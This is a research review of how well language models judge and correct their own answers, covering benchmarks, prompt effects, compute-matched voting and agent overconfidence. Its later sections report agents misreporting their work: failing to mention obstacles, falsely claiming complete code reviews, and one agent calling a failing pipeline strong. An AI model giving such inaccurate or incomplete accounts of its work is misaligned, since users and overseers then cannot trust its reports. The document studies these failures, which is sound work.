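Suppose a model first gives a verdict and revises only the answers it flags. Let $a$ be its first-attempt accuracy. It flags a share $w$ of its wrong answers and repairs a flagged wrong answer with probability $r$. It also flags a share $f$ of its right answers and spoils a flagged right answer with probability $d$. Wrong answers make up $1-a$ of all questions, so the wrong-to-right share is $(1-a)\,w\,r$. The right-to-wrong share is $a\,f\,d$, and the change in accuracy is

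$$\text{gain} = (1-a)\,w\,r - a\,f\,d$$

Take the judge from the table above, with $w = 0.6$ and $f = 0.1$, and suppose that $r = 0.4$ and $d = 0.5$. For 1,000 questions the counts are:

| | 80% accurate model | 90% accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers at first | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Repaired | 48 | 24 |
| Right answers at first | 800 | 900 |
| Flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Spoiled | 40 | 45 |
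| Change in accuracy | +0.8 points | −2.1 points |

The same judge raises the weaker model's accuracy but lowers the stronger one's, because the stronger model has half as many errors to repair and more right answers to lose. Of the answers the judge flags, 60% are wrong for the weaker model but only 40% for the stronger one. With these values of $w$, $r$, $f$ and $d$, review stops improving accuracy once a model's initial accuracy reaches $wr/(wr+fd) = 0.24/0.29$, or about 83%.

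Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, rearrange the formula into a condition on the verdicts. Review pays if

$$\frac{w}{f} > \frac{a\,d}{(1-a)\,r}$$

The judge in the example is six times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one. That ratio must exceed 5 for the 80% model and 11.25 for the 90% model. Reitich shows that at 75% accuracy, the repair rate for wrong answers must be at least three times the rate at which right answers become wrong, and at 95% accuracy, at least 19 times. If review makes more than about 5% of a 95% accurate model's right answers wrong, even repairing every error would not make up the loss.

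A tester who has confidence scores instead of verdicts can choose how low the confidence must be before the model revises. A stricter cut-off lowers $f$, but the model then also revises fewer of its wrong answers. Chen, Qu and Wang simulate a case with $a = 0.74$, $r = 0.28$ and $d = 0.96$. Confidence with a respectable AUROC of 0.80 yields a gain of only 0.26 points at the best cut-off. They therefore call review worthwhile only if it gains at least one point.

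The example keeps all four rates fixed to isolate the effect of accuracy, but real models differ in the rates too. In Li's experiment, the model with 94% accuracy repaired 17% of its errors, while the two weaker models repaired 27% and 29%. This suggests that a strong model's remaining errors are harder to repair, but the evidence is weak because the 17% is based on only 30 errors. Chen, Qu and Wang expect $d$ to be close to 1 on open-ended questions, where almost any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but it was close to zero when they ran a very small model on GSM8K. Reitich also found that rates pooled over easy and hard problems can predict badly when the mixture changes. The rates therefore have to be measured with the model, prompts and kind of questions that the claim is about.

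### Answer keys and weak first attempts

Kamoi and colleagues examined why papers disagreed about whether models could correct themselves. They found that many of the positive results came from experiments that favoured self-correction. They call a set-up *unrealistic* if it uses information that no user would have, such as the correct answer. They call it *unfair* if users could run it but the first answer is worse than the model could have given with the available resources.

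Some experiments leak the correct answers through the stopping rule or the feedback. The original RCI experiments stopped the review once an answer matched the key, and one Reflexion experiment told the model whether its answer matched. Using the key in the stopping rule sets $w$ to 1 and $f$ to 0, so the gain becomes $(1-a)\,r$, which can't be negative however poor the model's judgement is.

On multiple-choice questions, access to the answer key can account for almost all of a model's improvement. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge. Its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% after up to two reviews, with the key used to stop reviewing once an answer was correct. Replacing each wrong answer with a random untried option, up to twice, would correct half of the errors and reach about 88%. Without the key, one review cut GPT-3.5's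 accuracy to 38.1%. A sound multi-round test makes the model decide when to stop, as *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does, with a limit of five turns.

Weak first prompts also inflate the gain, by lowering $a_1$. Kamoi and colleagues found this problem in Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output. Some of its first-attempt prompts contained worked examples with wrong labels, while the review prompts described the task properly. In studies of harmful text, researchers often told the model to be harmless only at the review stage. Leaving out a request to reason step by step can have the same effect. Tie and colleagues report that, on average, Self-Refine raised accuracy on GSM8K from 86.46% to 91.74%, but a single attempt with step-by-step reasoning reached 91.96%.

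What counts as a fair first attempt depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model can correct itself unaided, the first attempt and the revision must use the same model and the same information. If the model can use a search engine during review, it should also have one for the first attempt. A code interpreter is an exception, since there is no program to run until the model has written one. If the claim is only that the final answers are better than those from other methods, the first attempt may be weak, but the comparison must include strong alternatives that use a similar amount of compute.

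Applying these standards, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study up to May 2024 in which prompting alone let models correct themselves on general tasks. They made an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as naming several politicians born in New York, because the model can check each name separately. The standards also cover negative results, so a paper that reports failure should have used strong review prompts.

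### Leading review prompts

The wording of a review prompt can push the model towards a particular verdict. Kumar and colleagues' prompt begins "There might be an error in the solution above", and the prompt in the yogurt example told GPT-3.5 to find problems. Such wording can make a model flag more wrong answers and more right ones, which raises both $w$ and $f$. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) observed this kind of trade-off between keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones when it used prompts to change models' behaviour. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) warns that overly directive prompts may produce blind obedience and uses a neutral prompt instead. Even a short question can mislead a model. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), repeatedly asking Llama3-8B "Are you sure?" lowered its accuracy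 on GSM8K.

Neutral wording does not settle the matter. Huang and colleagues tried three prompts that left open whether the answer was right. Llama 2 scored as follows after one review:

| Review prompt | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| Assume the answer could be correct or incorrect, and report serious problems | 43.5% | 37.5% |
| Determine whether the answer is correct, and if it is wrong, find the problems | 46.5% | 26.0% |
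| Verify whether the answer is correct, and explain | 58.0% | 24.0% |

The prompt that did the least harm on word problems did the most harm on commonsense questions. A result from one prompt therefore applies only to that prompt and task, and a claim about the model requires testing several. A high share of changed answers is a warning sign, because a model that replaces nearly every answer is not using the review to tell good answers from bad. Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns in the word game Codenames, and its score fell.

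### Answers and verdicts that a script cannot read

Testers usually extract the final answer with a script and count an unreadable answer as wrong. If the first attempt runs out of tokens before it states an answer and the review states one, the script records a repair, even if the reasoning had already reached that answer. If the review runs out of tokens, the script records a loss. Chen, Qu and Wang split the change in accuracy into three parts:

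$$\text{change} = \text{change among pairs with both answers readable} + \text{right answers gained from unreadable ones} - \text{right answers lost to unreadable ones}$$

Each part is a share of all questions, and only the first clearly comes from changed answers. For Qwen3.5-2B on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, review seemed to lower accuracy by 5.3 points when the prompts often led to cut-off answers. After the researchers clarified the prompts and raised the token limits, it seemed to raise accuracy by 8.0 points. The readable pairs contributed +0.4 points in the first case and −2.3 in the second, so unreadable answers had produced both the apparent harm and the apparent benefit.

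The largest apparent gain in the main part of the experiment, which excluded a smaller check on much larger models, was 14.5 points for Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, and it shrank in the same way. The script could not read about 20% of the first answers, and the pairs in which it could read both answers contributed 0.8 points of the gain. When the researchers took the finished reasoning from both attempts and forced the model to end each with an answer letter, the gain fell to 5.3 points. They do not determine whether the remaining gain comes from real corrections among the unreadable answers or from the forced ending, which is itself a new request to the model.

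In one case, a fix that takes little compute worked better than review. The researchers took unreadable answers that Qwen3.5-4B had given to GSM8K problems under the old prompts and had the model continue from the words "Therefore, my final answer is". This produced the right answer in 63.5% of cases, compared with 19.2% for two rounds of review.

Unreadable verdicts can also inflate recall, depending on how the scoring script counts them. If a model gives no readable verdict on 20% of its wrong answers and the script counts those cases as flags, recall on wrong answers rises by 20 points even though the model detected no additional errors. Counting unreadable verdicts as acceptances can likewise inflate recall on right answers. Testers should report unreadable verdicts as a separate group.

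### Majority voting at equal cost

Review takes extra computation, and a model can often use extra computation to gain accuracy without judging its answers. The simplest way is majority voting. A revision method that beats a single attempt may still be less accurate than majority voting with the same amount of computation.

Huang and colleagues compared voting with debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers. One round of debate, which takes six responses, scored 83.2% on GSM8K, higher than a vote among three responses (82.5%) but lower than a vote among six (85.3%). Two rounds of debate, which take nine responses, scored 83.0%, while a vote among nine scored 88.2%.

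Mirzaei matched compute more finely, by counting every token that a method generates, including critiques and verdicts. The experiment tested seven methods on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. For each question, Mirzaei sampled 16 independent answers once, then repeatedly drew smaller groups from them. This gave the accuracy of voting for every number of answers up to 16, which Mirzaei compared with each method's accuracy at the number of tokens it used.

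No method reliably beat the vote in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, the method did reliably worse, though only two of those results remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In all 18 comparisons where a model inspected its own output, the method did worse than the vote, which is harder to attribute to chance.

One of Mirzaei's tests leaves compute out of the comparison. The model wrote eight answers and picked the best, and its pick was compared with the most frequent of the same eight, chosen by voting. Voting beat the model's pick by 8.0 and 11.3 points on the two benchmarks at 1.5 billion parameters, but by only 2.0 and 1.3 points at 7 billion, too little to distinguish from zero. Rewriting still trailed voting at 7 billion parameters, with Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion with forced retries 3.6 to 10.1 points behind.

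Other comparisons favour revision. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that, without any training, successive refinement beat parallel voting at matched compute for several open-weight model families. *PAG* (2025) trained a small model to revise and found that revision beat parallel sampling with four times the budget. Voting is therefore a baseline that revision methods have to beat, and some may do so. Voting also requires answers that a script can match, so it is of little use for essays.

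A comparison at equal compute should also state whether it counts the tokens a model reads or only those it generates. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a verifier generates about 44,800 tokens per problem and reads about 71,600, while one attempt at a solution generates about 5,300 and reads about 800. The verifier therefore uses as many tokens as about 8 attempts if only generated tokens count, and about 19 if tokens read are included. Review also involves more reading than a new attempt, because the model must reread its first answer.

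### A protocol

The following procedure needs an answer key for scoring but never shows it to the model.

1. Collect enough questions to get at least 60 right and 60 wrong first answers, the minimum that Chen, Qu and Wang aimed for. A model that is right 95% of the time needs about 1,200 questions.
2. Put every requirement of the task in the first prompt, and allow enough tokens. If the script can't read an answer, have the model continue the same response and state its answer. Record how often this happens.
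3. In a separate conversation, show the model each question with its answer and ask for a verdict in neutral words. Report recall on right answers, recall on wrong answers, balanced accuracy and the share of unreadable verdicts.
4. Return to the saved first answers and ask for a review, again in neutral words. Fix the number of rounds in advance or let the model decide when to stop. Report both accuracies, the wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong shares, and McNemar's test. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with at least one other wording.
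5. Combine the two runs by keeping the first answer where the verdict was "correct" and taking the second where it was "incorrect". This requires no new output from the model and yields $w$, $r$, $f$ and $d$ for the break-even formula. If confidence numbers replace verdicts, choose the cut-off on half of the questions and report the gain on the other half.
6. Add up the tokens for the first answer, the verdict and the review, and give majority voting the same budget on the same questions. If an answer takes 300 tokens, a verdict 50 and a review 550, the total of 900 pays for three votes.

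## How well models judge their own answers without special training

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer. Across seven tasks, including dialogue and code, the method raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average. The gains were large for dialogue, where the score depends on which reply a judge prefers, and close to zero for mathematical word problems.

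In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, a model that fails at a task writes a note on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. With this method, GPT-4 solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, compared with 80% without it. Automated tests detected the failures, so the result is weak evidence about the model's own judgement.

Huang and colleagues then tested review without the answer key. GPT-3.5's gain on GSM8K had depended on using the key to decide when to stop reviewing, and without it, review lowered the accuracy of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This hardly conflicts with Self-Refine's results on word problems, which also showed almost no gain.

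### Retesting the 2023 methods

Tie and colleagues later ran both methods on about 100 questions from each of several datasets and averaged the results over several models. They tested Reflexion both with and without outside tools such as a search engine. The table shows changes in percentage points from a plain first answer.

| Dataset | First answer | Self-Refine | Reflexion without tools | Reflexion with tools |
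|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 80.76% | +4.73 | −11.24 | +7.22 |
| CommonSenseQA | 79.96% | +1.10 | −16.07 | +2.25 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.56% | +22.13 | +0.69 | +8.29 |
| GSM8K | 86.46% | +5.28 | −18.82 | +3.41 |
| AQUA (algebra) | 61.23% | +8.23 | −12.90 | +7.00 |
| MATH | 75.12% | +6.65 | −10.11 | +6.24 |

Without tools, Reflexion lowered accuracy on five of the six datasets. Tie and colleagues suggest that weaker models got stuck on wrong answers. That alone would not lower accuracy, so either the reviews also changed some right answers to wrong ones, or Reflexion's first attempts were less accurate than the answers models gave without it.

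Self-Refine raised accuracy on all six, which seems to contradict Huang and colleagues. A weak first prompt can explain the gain on GSM8K, where a single attempt with step-by-step reasoning did just as well, but not the gains on MATH and AQUA, where step-by-step prompting scored about nine points below Self-Refine. Extra computation might explain those gains, but the main results don't include a majority vote using the same amount of computation.

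The 22-point gain on GPQA is the least reliable. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, but first answers scored only 18.56%. Many of those answers were probably missing or in the wrong format, which a second attempt can fix without the model judging whether its answer was correct. Results also differed between models in ways the averages don't show. DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to its first-attempt accuracy on most tasks, whichever methods it used.

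### Puzzles with easily checked answers

Stav and colleagues tested whether review helps on tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to find. Their clearest case is Boolean satisfiability (SAT). Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x14 or x19", and the model must set every variable to true or false so that all the clauses hold. Their example has 19 variables, which allow 524,288 settings, but only 40 clauses to check.

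Two of those clauses are "not x8, or x19" and "not x8, or not x19". If x8 is true, the first requires x19 to be true and the second requires it to be false, so any setting that makes x8 true breaks one of them. A model can find this error by checking the clauses one at a time, without solving the puzzle again.

The researchers gave 234 such puzzles to Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini 3 Pro. They also used about 500 open questions and 400 multiple-choice questions from BBEH, 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert knowledge, and three word games. Google withdrew its Gemini 3 Pro preview partway through the study, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro instead for HLE and two of the games.

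For SAT and the games, a single review prompt instructed the model to check the answer and replace it if necessary. For BBEH and HLE, the model first wrote a critique and then a new answer. No prompt indicated whether the first answer was right. In Wordle and Hangman, the review prompt attributed the model's guess to "another player", so the model was not told that it was judging its own work.

The table gives the four outcomes as percentages of all questions, in this order: repaired (0→1), spoiled (1→0), right both times (1→1) and wrong both times (0→0).

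| Model | SAT | BBEH, open | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 / 2.1 / 32.5 / 32.9 | 12.7 / 4.1 / 12.9 / 70.2 | 8.5 / 9.75 / 18.0 / 63.75 | 9.0 / 6.0 / 3.5 / 81.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 / 0 / 75.6 / 6.4 | 9.9 / 6.8 / 22.0 / 61.3 | 12.75 / 13.25 / 21.75 / 52.25 | 11.0 / 8.5 / 2.5 / 78.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 / 0.4 / 78.2 / 6.8 | 14.1 / 2.4 / 32.9 / 50.6 | 7.0 / 3.25 / 35.75 / 54.0 | 15.0 / 8.5 / 5.0 / 71.5 |
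| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 / 0.4 / 60.3 / 16.7 | 14.8 / 9.6 / 28.6 / 47.0 | 15.5 / 9.75 / 32.25 / 42.5 | 15.5 / 8.5 / 8.0 / 68.0 |
| Gemini Pro (3 or 2.5) | 3.0 / 0 / 97.0 / 0 | 1.8 / 0.4 / 80.5 / 17.3 | 4.0 / 2.93 / 81.07 / 12.0 | 10.56 / 9.32 / 24.84 / 55.28 |

On SAT, review raised every model's accuracy significantly. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.64% to 93.59%, and Mistral Large from 34.62% to 64.96%. Review changed at most 2.1% of answers from correct to incorrect, compared with up to 13.25% on the other tests. When results were pooled across models, second answers were more accurate than first answers on every benchmark, but on HLE and the multiple-choice part of BBEH the gain was significant only for DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

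The difference is larger as a share of the answers that were initially correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 11% of the HLE questions correctly, but review turned 77% of those correct answers (8.5 of the 11 percentage points) into wrong ones. On SAT, it kept all of its correct answers. Four of the five models scored between 9.5% and 16.5% on HLE, so many of their correct answers there were probably guesses that a second attempt was unlikely to repeat. Accuracy still rose slightly because the models started with so many wrong answers that could be corrected.

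Differences between the prompts may explain part of the gains. On BBEH, the first prompt told the model to be a "precise" answering engine and specified the output format, while the later prompts asked for a consistency check and allowed step-by-step thinking. This resembles the weak first attempts that Kamoi and colleagues criticised, although Stav and colleagues checked that the review prompts added no new task information. The comparison on HLE is fairer because the first prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning. Gains on HLE ranged from 1.2 to 7.0 points.

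The SAT prompts also differ, since only the review prompt spelled out the clause-by-clause check. Adding that instruction to the first prompt might have produced some of the improvement without a review. The difference in prompts less easily explains why the models kept nearly all their right answers, since a model that could not recognise a valid setting would have replaced more of them. The study does not compare review with majority voting, so it doesn't show that review is the best use of the extra computation.

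Results were mixed in the word games, where there is often no single right move. Review raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's Wordle score from 0.088 to 0.275 and DeepSeek V3.1's Hangman score from 42.5 to 51.67. Mistral Large's Wordle score fell from 0.018 to 0.003 even though review changed a recorded 0.0% of its guesses, so differences of that size can arise by chance between runs.

### Whether checkable tasks gain more

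BBEH contains 23 tasks, so Stav and colleagues could test their idea within one benchmark. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each task from 1 to 100 for how easy an answer is to verify, and again for how much reasoning the task requires. They compared these ratings with the average change in accuracy after review, using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

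| Task | Verifiability | Reasoning | Change after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (logic grids) | 36 | 97 | +16.2 points |
| Object counting | 70 | 34 | +10.1 |
| Word sorting | 74 | 46 | +7.9 |
| Dyck languages (matching brackets) | 83 | 66 | +3.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 32 | 90 | −2.1 |
| Movie recommendation | 8 | 12 | −4.3 |

Ratings of verifiability correlated with the average gain at 0.65, and ratings of reasoning at 0.54. Tasks that rated low on both, such as movie recommendation, gained almost nothing or lost accuracy. First-attempt accuracy had almost no correlation with the gain (0.05), so the pattern does not simply reflect harder tasks having more errors to repair.

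This evidence is still modest. Averaging over models strengthens such correlations, and for single models the correlation with verifiability ranged from 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro. The two raters agreed closely, but both are language models and may make the same mistakes about what is easy to check. They rated answers to the Brackets task as the easiest to verify, yet the gain on that task was small.

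The correlation with reasoning could also arise simply because the first prompt discouraged long reasoning and the later one permitted it. The tasks that need the most reasoning would then gain the most, even if the model never detected an error. The results for zebra puzzles fit this, since these puzzles had the largest gain and the highest reasoning score but only a middling score for verifiability. Repeating the experiment with step-by-step reasoning in the first prompt would test this explanation.

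### Open-ended questions

RefineBench (Lee et al.) tests 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, the humanities and mathematics. Essays and legal arguments have no separate clauses to check, so each problem comes with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1 grades each answer against the checklist, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion.

The models revised their answers over up to five turns. In the self-guided version, they had to find the problems themselves and could stop when they judged the answer good enough. In the guided version, the next prompt listed the criteria the answer had failed. This is outside feedback, so only the self-guided version tests self-evaluation.

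| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, self-guided | Fifth turn, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| o3-mini | 19.5% | 18.7% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

No model gained more than 2.6 points on its own. Most stopped after three or four turns on average, when most of their answers were still failing. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became 69.7% shorter after the first turn. In one example, it tried several approaches to a probability problem on its first attempt, but by the third turn it only confirmed that the earlier solution was consistent.

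In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues gave the models the full checklist without saying which criteria they had failed. After five turns, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 75.8% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 70B's pass rate rose from 4.7% to 48.2%. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can repair their answers but have trouble identifying what to repair. The experiment supports the claim about repairing answers better than the claim about identifying errors, because the checklist also tells the models what the grader expects. The question may not have made that clear, and the models did not have the checklist on their first attempts. Including it in the prompt for the first attempt would show how much of the gain comes from knowing the requirements.

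### Why the studies disagree

RefineBench's all-or-nothing scoring can hide real improvement, since an answer that fails three criteria still scores zero after the model fixes two of them. But many models rose above 90% in the guided runs, which used the same scoring, so the scoring does reflect repairs when a model is told what to fix.

More of the difference comes from the task. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench. Results also varied by subject within RefineBench. Self-guided revision raised Claude Opus 4.1's score by 7.8 points in law, while most models gained little in science and mathematics.

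The choice of models also matters. Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and found similar gains, 1.2 points on HLE and 1.8 on RefineBench. The larger gains on HLE came from weaker models. The comparison with Tie and colleagues is less direct because their averages combine many models and their first prompts differ.

Together, these results support a narrower claim than either side made in 2023. Models without special training can often find and fix their errors when the question itself supplies an explicit test, as SAT problems do. When a question requires expert knowledge or a sense of what a reader wants, having models review their answers brings small gains at best and often makes a large share of the correct answers wrong.

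### Long tasks for agents

An *agent* is a model that uses tools over many steps, for example to read files, run commands or control a robot. Users rarely watch every step, so they depend on the agent's own evaluation of the whole piece of work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured this self-evaluation on 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines in four files.

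A fresh copy of the model that wrote the patch estimated the chance of success at several points. Before the work began, the copy received only the task and the existing code. During the work, it received the steps taken so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, and was asked either just to give an estimate or to look for bugs first. It could read the code but not run it.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
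|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate afterwards | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC afterwards | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success, and their estimates barely separated good patches from bad ones. On tasks that failed, 62% of all estimates were at least 70%. On tasks that succeeded, only 11% were below 30%.

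All three models seemed slightly worse at distinguishing successes from failures after seeing the finished patch than before starting the work, but with as few as 22 successes per model, none of the differences is statistically significant. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it was unsure of the name of a browser setting, then raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible patch that in fact failed.

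Confidence fell as the work went on but did not become more accurate. Claude Opus 4.5's mean estimate of its chance of success dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its real success rate. The estimate dropped about as much on tasks it completed successfully as on tasks it failed, so a rule that stopped the agent when its confidence fell would have ended successful attempts as well as failing ones.

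Asking models to look for bugs first helped, but the effect differed between models. One patch added a field to a list of fields to fetch. A plain review estimated its chance of success at 85%. The search for bugs found that another function would still leave the field out of the output, and the estimate was 25%. The patch failed. For Claude and Gemini, the instruction lowered estimates more on failed tasks than on successful ones, but the difference was not significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered both by about the same amount, 12 and 11 points. Simply rescaling that model's original estimates reduced its calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the search for bugs.

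The overconfidence is not explained by models favouring their own work. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, ratings were overconfident whichever model wrote the patch and whichever model rated it. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 19 points.

*ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on machine learning research, includes an example of how such errors persist. In one log, the agent wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its method scored about 17 and the baseline scored 3,395. It made this and similar statements after changing code or starting a job, without comparing its results with the baseline.

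### Newer agents

*EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026) tests eight models on tasks that an agent carries out in a physical setting. For all eight, assessments after the task were more accurate than forecasts. This seems to contradict the coding study by Kaddour and colleagues, but the two studies mostly measured different things. In the coding study, early forecasts were better for ranking tasks, but Gemini and Claude overestimated less afterwards. An agent that sees the results of its actions also has better evidence than one that reads code it can't run. The eight models still overestimated how much they had completed, by 10.6 to 22.0 points in the later stages of the work.

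Two other recent studies compare agents' claims of success with an independent check. Models write programs that control a robot arm in *CodeActionBench* (2026) and operate a computer in *CURA* (2026). The published counts show what share of success claims were right and what share of failures the agent presented as successes.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Success claims that were right | Failures claimed as successes |
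|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, robot tasks | 55 of 75 (73%) | 54 of 57 (95%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Claude Opus 5, robot tasks | 37 of 75 (49%) | 36 of 49 (73%) | 13 of 38 (34%) |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, computer tasks | 290 of 361 (80%) | 267 of 331 (81%) | 64 of 71 (90%) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, computer tasks | 113 of 361 (31%) | 96 of 214 (45%) | 118 of 248 (48%) |

Qwen3.7-Plus was right in 81% of its claims of success, but it solved 80% of the tasks overall, so these claims added almost no information. It never declared failure. The much weaker UI-TARS declared failure 142 times, and it had succeeded in 45% of the cases where it claimed success, compared with 31% of all tasks. *CURA* attributes the difference between the two agents to capability, but their developers also trained them differently, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

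GPT-6 Astra's claims were much more informative. It succeeded in 73% of attempts overall and in 95% of those where it claimed success, and it presented only three of its 20 failures as successes. It may not have recognised all of the other 17 as failures, because some attempts ran out of budget before it could report anything. The sample is small, and robot tasks let an agent look at the result, much as SAT lets a model check each clause. Still, the results show that the overconfidence of early 2026 is not a fixed property of agents.

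### Obstacles that agents leave out of their reports

An agent's final report may also mislead even when the agent's judgement is sound. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card's summary, which calls these "known obstacles".

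This finding concerns what models report, and doesn't show whether their judgement is good or bad. A model that can't find a file has that failure in its record of the task, so it may have judged correctly that the work was incomplete even if its report omits the failure. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. An instruction to mention obstacles doesn't identify the ones the model met, so in many cases the model probably had the information already. Testing the models' judgement would require asking them directly whether the task was complete and comparing their replies with the facts.

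Other developers' models have this problem too. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to describe the scope of their review. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

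In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the report was misleading. It either claimed a complete review, as in 52.8% of these runs, or did not mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews and never simply omitted the gap. Grok-4.6 did so in only 8 of 82 but omitted the gap in another 54. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

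The list of files these agents had opened was in their transcripts, so they did not have to judge whether an answer was right. Some may have lost track of the list, and others may have had it available and left it out. The effect on the user is the same, but the remedies differ. A checklist that software fills in from the transcript would correct the report, but it would not help an agent recognise a faulty patch.

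Conversely, a model can give a convincing account of an error it had not detected. After Lee revealed who had written the three exam answers, one model attributed its mistakes to stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. In the basic version of the task, that model had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six models.

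## Why self-evaluation is often weak

A model may approve its own wrong answer because it lacks the knowledge to see the error, does not apply the knowledge it has to its own text, favours its own output, or detects an error without finding where it is. The wording of the review prompt may also lead a model to abandon a right answer. Several of these causes can act at once, so the most useful experiments change one condition and hold the others fixed.

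### Shared gaps in knowledge

Suppose a model has learned the wrong capital for a country. It gives that city as its answer, then checks the answer against the same wrong fact, so it misses the error. If this is the main reason self-evaluation is weak, a judge with different training should catch more errors.

However, different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

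A judge that checks answers against its own can't catch errors it shares with the model it is judging. Suppose both models get the same 70 of 100 four-option questions right and the other 30 wrong. If their wrong choices are random, they match on about 10 of the 30, and the judge approves those errors. If they match on 60% of the 30, the judge approves 18 errors, and the other model appears to be 88% accurate. A model that judges itself this way and repeats its earlier answers approves all 30.

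Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture, so using a different model as the judge may help less as models improve. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this pattern. If the key is wrong, accurate models will tend to agree on the true answer, and the researchers will count that agreement as a shared error.

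Lu and colleagues tested whether a different judge helps, using 37 models and nine benchmarks. They measured *verifier gain*, the accuracy of the answers a judge accepts minus the accuracy of all answers. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 54 right and 16 wrong, so 77% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 17 points. If the judge accepts 80% of the wrong answers instead, the gain shrinks to 3 points.

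Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other families. Similarity itself seemed to matter. Among 12 of the models, pairs whose solutions were more alike accepted each other's wrong answers more often. Reinforcement learning made Qwen models better at solving problems, but they also accepted more of their own errors. This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that training a model to answer does not teach it to judge.

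Comparing gains is somewhat unfair to self-judgement. The judge that adds 17 points to a 60% accurate model adds only 5 to a 90% accurate one, because there are fewer errors to remove. A strong model therefore often has less room to improve accuracy when it judges itself than when it judges weaker models from other families. Lu and colleagues also suggest that reasoning models already check their work while they answer. If so, the remaining errors are the ones this checking missed, and a second check by the same model is likely to miss them too.

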